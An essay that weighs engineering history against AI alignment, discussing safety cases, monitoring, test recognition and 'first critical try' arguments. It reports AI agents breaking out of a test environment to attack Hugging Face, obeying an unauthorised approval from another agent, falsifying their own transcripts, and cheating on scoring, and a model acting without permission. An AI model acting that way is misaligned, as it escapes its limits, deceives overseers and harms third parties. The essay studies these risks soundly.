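
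According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. But some agents declined to join the attack and wrote that it was unethical. Others objected, then dropped their objections when another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

OpenAI then measured the effect of its usual safeguards. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into systems in these tests more than a hundredfold, so part of the good behaviour that ChatGPT's users see may come from these safeguards. They would not make a large test safe by themselves, since a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven and a single agent started the main message board.

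OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which AI models read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That claim may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Monitoring of this kind also depends on accurate records. METR found that the agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained at least one false entry, all of them small. METR's review was limited too, because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

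In response, the company paused some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, and Axios reported that it was delaying the release of its next model, Astra. It now rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the default had been to continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as NASA's rules had done before the *Challenger* teleconference.

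Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### Ten failures that trial and error reduced

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included flattery, deception, power-seeking and giving in to tricks that get round safety rules. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

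Five agents worked on each fault at once. Each agent read published research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that achieved 50 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 33 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

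For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Results from training against only one benchmark did not carry over. The researchers tested whether their methods extrapolated, which Stephenson never did with his girders, but even their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones.

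Chen and colleagues do not claim to have eliminated the faults. In the runs they used to compare versions of their system, the methods for reducing flattery achieved 23 and 29 per cent of the possible improvement.

They also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven faults. On every fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents also drew on human work, and 98 per cent of their methods for flattery used one approach that researchers had already published.

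In a separate trial, the researchers used a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released model. That score is impressive for so little data, but the test covers only the faults that the researchers chose to measure.

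A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

Trial and error worked here for much the same reasons as in anaesthesia. The faults were known, tests revealed them within an hour, and a bad attempt took half an hour of computing. Chen and colleagues say that their approach cannot work on a fault that has no benchmark, and that they did not check whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. They also expect harder faults to appear only in work that lasts for days, where each trial is slow and expensive. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already had the correct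 answers for days before the attack.

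## Whether the engineering record applies to AI alignment

No railway girder can prove anything about a language model. The history of engineering can still make some claims about AI more believable, and people who treat that history as a warning are usually making five of them:

1. Alignment training works in the conditions where developers have tested it.
2. Nobody knows where it stops working.
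3. Developers will use it beyond those conditions.
4. It may therefore fail at a point nobody can name beforehand.
5. The first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

Evidence that alignment training works, and that its limits are unknown, has to come from AI itself, and there is plenty of it. Hundreds of millions of people use the trained models, and researchers who have studied emergent misalignment for more than a year still disagree about its cause.

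Engineering history is most useful as evidence that developers will go beyond the tested range. Stephenson did so because of a soft riverbed, Cooper partly to avoid building piers in deep water, and the State of Washington because it was short of money. AI developers do it on purpose, since they build each new model to do things that earlier ones could not. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to newspaper reports quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, the newer model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. So a small advance on a released model can make alignment worse, though in this case OpenAI's tests caught the problem.

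This implies only that alignment training may fail somewhere unexpected. Medieval masons did not know where their rule of proportion would stop working, but they were safe because the limit lay far beyond anything they built. The history of bridges does not show whether the limit for alignment training is near or far.

The engineering cases don't support the claim that the first serious AI failure might be final, because people held an inquiry and built again after every accident described so far. That claim needs evidence that AI systems could become able to overpower people, and that a failure of alignment would make them try.

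### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people must align a sufficiently powerful AI on the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he allowed that people might solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He and Nate Soares made the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which compares alignment to space probes and nuclear reactors, and current practice to alchemy. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) discusses the space probes in detail.

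NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a fix. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth but could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

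Yudkowsky stresses that NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics exactly, had flown earlier probes, and tested carefully, but still failed because the real mission differed from every test. He thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space. His examples resemble Tacoma Narrows, where a good theory did not cover the danger, more than a craft without a theory. One commenter on the essay objected that Viking was lost to a mistake made on Earth, which more care could have prevented, so its loss is weak evidence about dangers that engineers can discover only during the real mission.

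Yudkowsky's main argument, which does not depend on rockets, is that any theory about how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments with AIs that could not. An AI that cannot win has a reason to behave well, and that reason disappears once it can. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The person could repay any number of these loans without ever facing the temptation to keep a billion dollars.

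The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties the critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In the simplest version, a single AI could do this alone. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to keep any single system from being in that position, but that it is harder to avoid the problem altogether while using superhuman agents throughout the economy.

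Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do this by learning what they need in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. On earlier flights, NASA had rehearsed almost everything except the touchdown. But rehearsing how an AI behaves when it is able to take over would require giving it that ability, so the rehearsal would itself be the critical try. The disagreement therefore depends on how closely a safe test can resemble the dangerous situation.

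One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described the problem in terms of control engineering, where a system fails if it drifts off course faster than someone can correct it. Viking lost its only channel for correction. Mars Observer drifted for eleven months with no sensor to show it. The commenter thought an AI could be worse than either spacecraft because it might act faster than people can respond, interfere with the means of correcting it, and hide what it was doing. Agents in the Hugging Face incident had already done a little of each. They attacked for two days without OpenAI detecting them, and studied how to alter their own records.

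### Learning from failures that people survive

Many alignment researchers think this argument undervalues ordinary trial and error. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay collects several of their replies. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments, much as in other research and development. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study the problem. Carlsmith notes that people can still learn from any failure that isn't catastrophic.

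Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied any of this. They say the question is whether people will learn enough, just as a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent already knows that selling paintings brings in money. That reply is fair, but another commenter identified a weakness in the essay too. If everyone agrees that some lessons carry over to stronger systems, the disagreement is about how much carries over, and historical analogies cannot determine that.

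Experiments can supply some of this evidence for models that are not dangerous. The methods that AI agents found for reducing known faults in small models still worked on larger ones, but a newer version can also do worse than the one before it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. So lessons carry over in part, at least across modest increases in capability. Nobody has comparable evidence about the step to AI that could overpower people.

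Another commenter argued that the debate depends on how likely an alignment failure is to produce a schemer, an AI that hides its aims while seeking power. A system that cheats on tests or handles unfamiliar situations badly can do a great deal of damage without trying to prevent its own correction. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users was a failure of this kind. The engineering record is a reasonable guide if most alignment failures are like that one, but it is too optimistic if many produce schemers.

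Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave another reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They argue that a system will have to prove itself where mistakes matter less before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Most businesses buy machinery this way, and it is a good argument against expecting sudden disaster from a deployed AI. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not deployed them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

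In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that developers can read and change every number inside a model and run it repeatedly from exactly the same state. No bridge engineer ever had such access, and it is the best reason to think that AI could turn out easier to make safe than a bridge. But developers can read the numbers without knowing what they mean. Belrose and Pope also expect training to leave little room for a secret plan that does not help the model do well, because training adjusts the whole network at once. But training favours whatever the scorer rewards, and OpenAI found that its scorers had sometimes rewarded cheating.

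A third reply is that steamboat owners learned from experience with their boilers, and travel became much safer well before Congress passed an effective law. OpenAI has stated a similar principle for AI. *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy* quotes the company as saying that releasing better models in steady steps helps people adapt and "helps us understand threats from real world use".

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few of its own staff a model built for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its release had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring, and then restored limited access. It learned from the failures much faster than steamboat owners, who took years, and without a disaster like their explosions. OpenAI published this account on 20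 July 2026, while it was discovering that other agents of its own had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier.

People learned how boilers fail from explosions that together killed thousands. They could learn this way only because each explosion destroyed a boat or two and left everyone else alive.

### How AI models differ from bridges

The greatest advantage of AI models is that testing them takes little time and money. Nobody could build the Dee bridge ten thousand times and load each copy until it broke, but developers can do something close to that with a model. They can also copy a model exactly and change one thing in the copy, which allows controlled experiments that Stephenson could not run. And they can examine a model's internals, as OpenAI's researchers did when they proposed using the persona feature as a warning sign of misalignment.

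A bridge, however, does not behave differently when an inspector is watching, and a model might. Suppose the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves in a fixed share of cases. Only the tests that it mistakes for real use can then reveal anything. The 3/n bound used for the Shuttle's run of safe flights becomes:

upper bound on real misconduct = 3 / (number of tests × share the model takes for real)

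With 10,000 tests and no misconduct seen, the bounds are as follows.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misconduct the tests can rule out |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.03% |
| 50% | Above 0.06% |
| 90% | Above 0.3% |
| 99% | Above 3% |
| All | Nothing |

A model's ability to recognise tests does little harm until it recognises nearly all of them. A developer who knows that a model recognises half its tests can run twice as many to compensate. If the model recognises 99 per cent, 10,000 tests give only as much information as 100 unrecognised ones, and the developer may not know this. These figures assume that the model hides bad behaviour whenever it recognises a test, and many models that recognise one may behave no differently. But a developer still needs some idea of how often the model recognised the tests to interpret a clean record.

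Copying also has a drawback, because copies can all fail at once. Suppose that each of 100 bridges has a 1 per cent chance of falling in a given year, and that they fail independently. On average one falls each year, and in about 37 per cent of years none does. Now suppose that 100 copies of a model share a fault, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it in all of them. The average is still one failure a year, but all 100 copies fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fails in the others. A long period without failures is therefore little evidence of how bad a failure would be. Real copies do not always all fail together. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but they were hardly independent of the others, because they were all exchanging messages.

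Developers can roll a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. This works when the developer still controls the model and the harm has not spread. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. Rolling back a model also could not return the private data that the agents took from Hugging Face.

Speed is the other great difference. Decades separated the collapses in Sibly and Walker's series, while OpenAI was deciding on the successor to GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Fast change lets developers fix a fault sooner, in the next version, but gives them less time to learn from each version before building on it. Doctors had used halothane for two years before they first reported liver failure in patients who had received it. If a company released a new version every three months, a fault that took two years to surface would have passed into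 eight versions before anyone noticed.

### Choosing the disasters

The objection to judging trimmed designs by the Dee bridge alone applies to the whole engineering record, because collapses are easier to remember than bridges that stand. Suppose a historian finds that engineers had gone beyond their tested range before each of ten famous disasters. If they did so 1,000 times in the same period, the risk was 1 per cent each time, and they may have been right to take it.

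Rough counts exist for two of the cases. The Dee was one of more than a hundred similar bridges in use or under construction. The true failure rate could have been higher than 1 per cent, because engineers strengthened or replaced bridges once warned. The Shuttle lost two missions in 135. Both designs later became notorious, so the failure rate for all engineering extrapolations is presumably lower.

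Yudkowsky's examples have the same weakness. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before it failed, and in a fair count it would be a success. He also uses the Maginot Line, the chain of French forts that German troops bypassed in 1940 by coming through the Ardennes forest. Commenters pointed out that Germany also had only one try at its invasion, and succeeded. Having one try does not by itself make success unlikely. People who defend building first also choose their examples selectively, since LeCun lists the telescope and the aeroplane because they worked.

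The bias makes each step look riskier than it was. It matters less for the narrower argument that a good record cannot guarantee safety, because one clear case, such as Tacoma Narrows, is enough to establish that. There is also a bias in the opposite direction. A failure that ended civilisation could not appear in any history book, so the fact that every recorded disaster was survivable is no evidence that the next one must be.

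A small risk also adds up if developers take it again and again. The chance of getting through a series of steps without a disaster is:

chance of no disaster = (1 − risk of step 1) × (1 − risk of step 2) × …

A 1 per cent risk of failure at each step leaves an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty steps. That may be acceptable for an ordinary technology, since people can rebuild after a failure. If one failure would be final, the risk has to fall with each step, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that it has to fall quickly. The table compares three ways a 1 per cent risk might change.

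| Risk at successive steps | Chance of no disaster in 100 steps | Chance if the steps never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 every time | 37% | None |
| 1 in 100, 1 in 101, 1 in 102 … | 50% | None |
| 1 in 100, 1 in 121, 1 in 144 … | 91% | 90% |

In the middle row, the risk falls at every step, but disaster is still certain in the end. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody knows the actual risk from AI. They also depend on the risks at different steps being independent. If developers learned something general about alignment early on, the later risks could fall together.

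### What could take the place of understanding

Boiler inspectors, anaesthetists and masons all managed risks that nobody could fully explain. Some of their methods have counterparts in AI.

**Stated limits.** Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that engineers first draw a boundary around the parts of a system they are responsible for. They then argue that the system is safe under particular conditions, called its operational design domain. For a bridge, these could include a maximum load and wind speed. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that can act on its surroundings. At OpenAI, the isolated test environment was supposed to be the boundary, and the agents got out of it.

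OpenAI has since proposed limits of another kind. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. People could raise the caps as they gained confidence in the safety methods. Each time a model was about to pass a cap, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce these rules.

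They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the word that came next)

The typical probability is a geometric mean. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among six equally likely words, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently after reinforcement learning. The reviewers at Tacoma also had a sensible measure, the weight of the deck compared with its traffic, but it did not account for wind.

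People also need to be able to see a limit in order to respect it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that at least two Soviet specialists had worked out, in secret reports, how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and instead wrote a prohibition into the manuals. The control room did not display the quantity that operators needed to know to obey it.

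**Small extensions.** In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models for evidence that its safeguards worked. A mason could have used a similar method, testing block arches of two sizes before building a third. To judge whether a step is small, an engineer has to know which quantity to measure. For the columns in the earlier example, going from 7 metres to 8 was safe and going from 7 to 15 was not, but an engineer who recorded only thickness would have seen no change in either case. Mowshowitz thinks the release cycle has become too fast, and wanted Anthropic to hold back its own next large models while it had the lead.

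**Inspection.** OpenAI now has a rough counterpart to the boiler inspectors' water test, which exposed a weak boiler whatever had weakened it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has teams of its strongest models try to escape the environments where it trains and tests models. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automatic classifiers check a model's internal activity at every word or fragment it produces, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost. Like a pulse oximeter, this monitoring may catch trouble early whatever the cause, but only if the trouble leaves a sign that somebody has learned to look for.

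**Independent inquiry.** The Challenger commission could demand records and question witnesses under public scrutiny, whereas METR's investigators went to OpenAI by arrangement with the company. Britain's AI Security Institute says it isn't trying to impose requirements, but hopes that shared best practice will later inform formal standards. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027. Fairbairn's boiler association also began as a voluntary scheme, and it later asked for official inquiries.

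### Safety cases

A safety case can bring these measures together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for "a given application in a given environment". Anthropic uses this definition, which comes from the AI Security Institute. Anthropic doubts that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world, but says a safety case should at least be clear enough to check, and ideally set an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release.

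Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Arguing that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm requires the least understanding of the model. Heyman's argument about cathedrals is similar, since he could show that the stone is nowhere near being crushed without knowing every force exactly. The argument from inability stops working as models become more capable. To argue instead that a powerful model is trustworthy, a developer needs to know under what conditions it would stop behaving well, and nobody knows that yet. Relying on AI advisers raises the same question about the advisers.

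In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines mainly call for developers to clean faulty tasks out of the training data, penalise models that exploit their tests, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and store agents' records so that nobody can alter them. They also call for urgent alerts to be able to pause a run automatically.

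Two of the guidelines deal with problems that bridge engineers never had. The first is that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop. Tracking this would supply the figure missing from the calculation of what clean tests can rule out. The second is that the automatic graders that reward a model should not be given its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide its actual reasoning.

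The September guidelines cover only training. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. Mowshowitz thought the September plan might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Alek Westover argues against relying on safety cases to decide when to slow down. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis while companies pressed them to agree, and dangerous work could continue with the auditors' approval. He also thinks a rule that blocks only dangerous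 releases acts too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. He would have the government slow AI research now, for instance by barring companies from using their newest models for research for six months, while others develop a science of risk assessment.

Westover's complaint about judgement is convincing for any safety case that rests on a model's good character. It is weaker for cases that rest on inability or containment, where an auditor can check specific claims, such as whether a model can reach the internet. Long, writing from within safety engineering, reaches a conclusion close to Westover's. He argues that anyone who applies the field's methods to advanced AI soon runs into the unsolved scientific questions studied as "agent foundations", the theory of how agents form and pursue goals.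 Neither objection shows that writing a safety case is useless. A developer who has to state the conditions in which a model is safe must at least admit when it is about to go beyond them, a requirement Stephenson did not face.

Much depends on who can reject the case. OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. Under the scheme Westover criticises, outside auditors could halt a company's work until it answered their concerns. The 1838 steamboat law, whose inspectors depended on fees from boat owners, had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law, which ended that arrangement, did.
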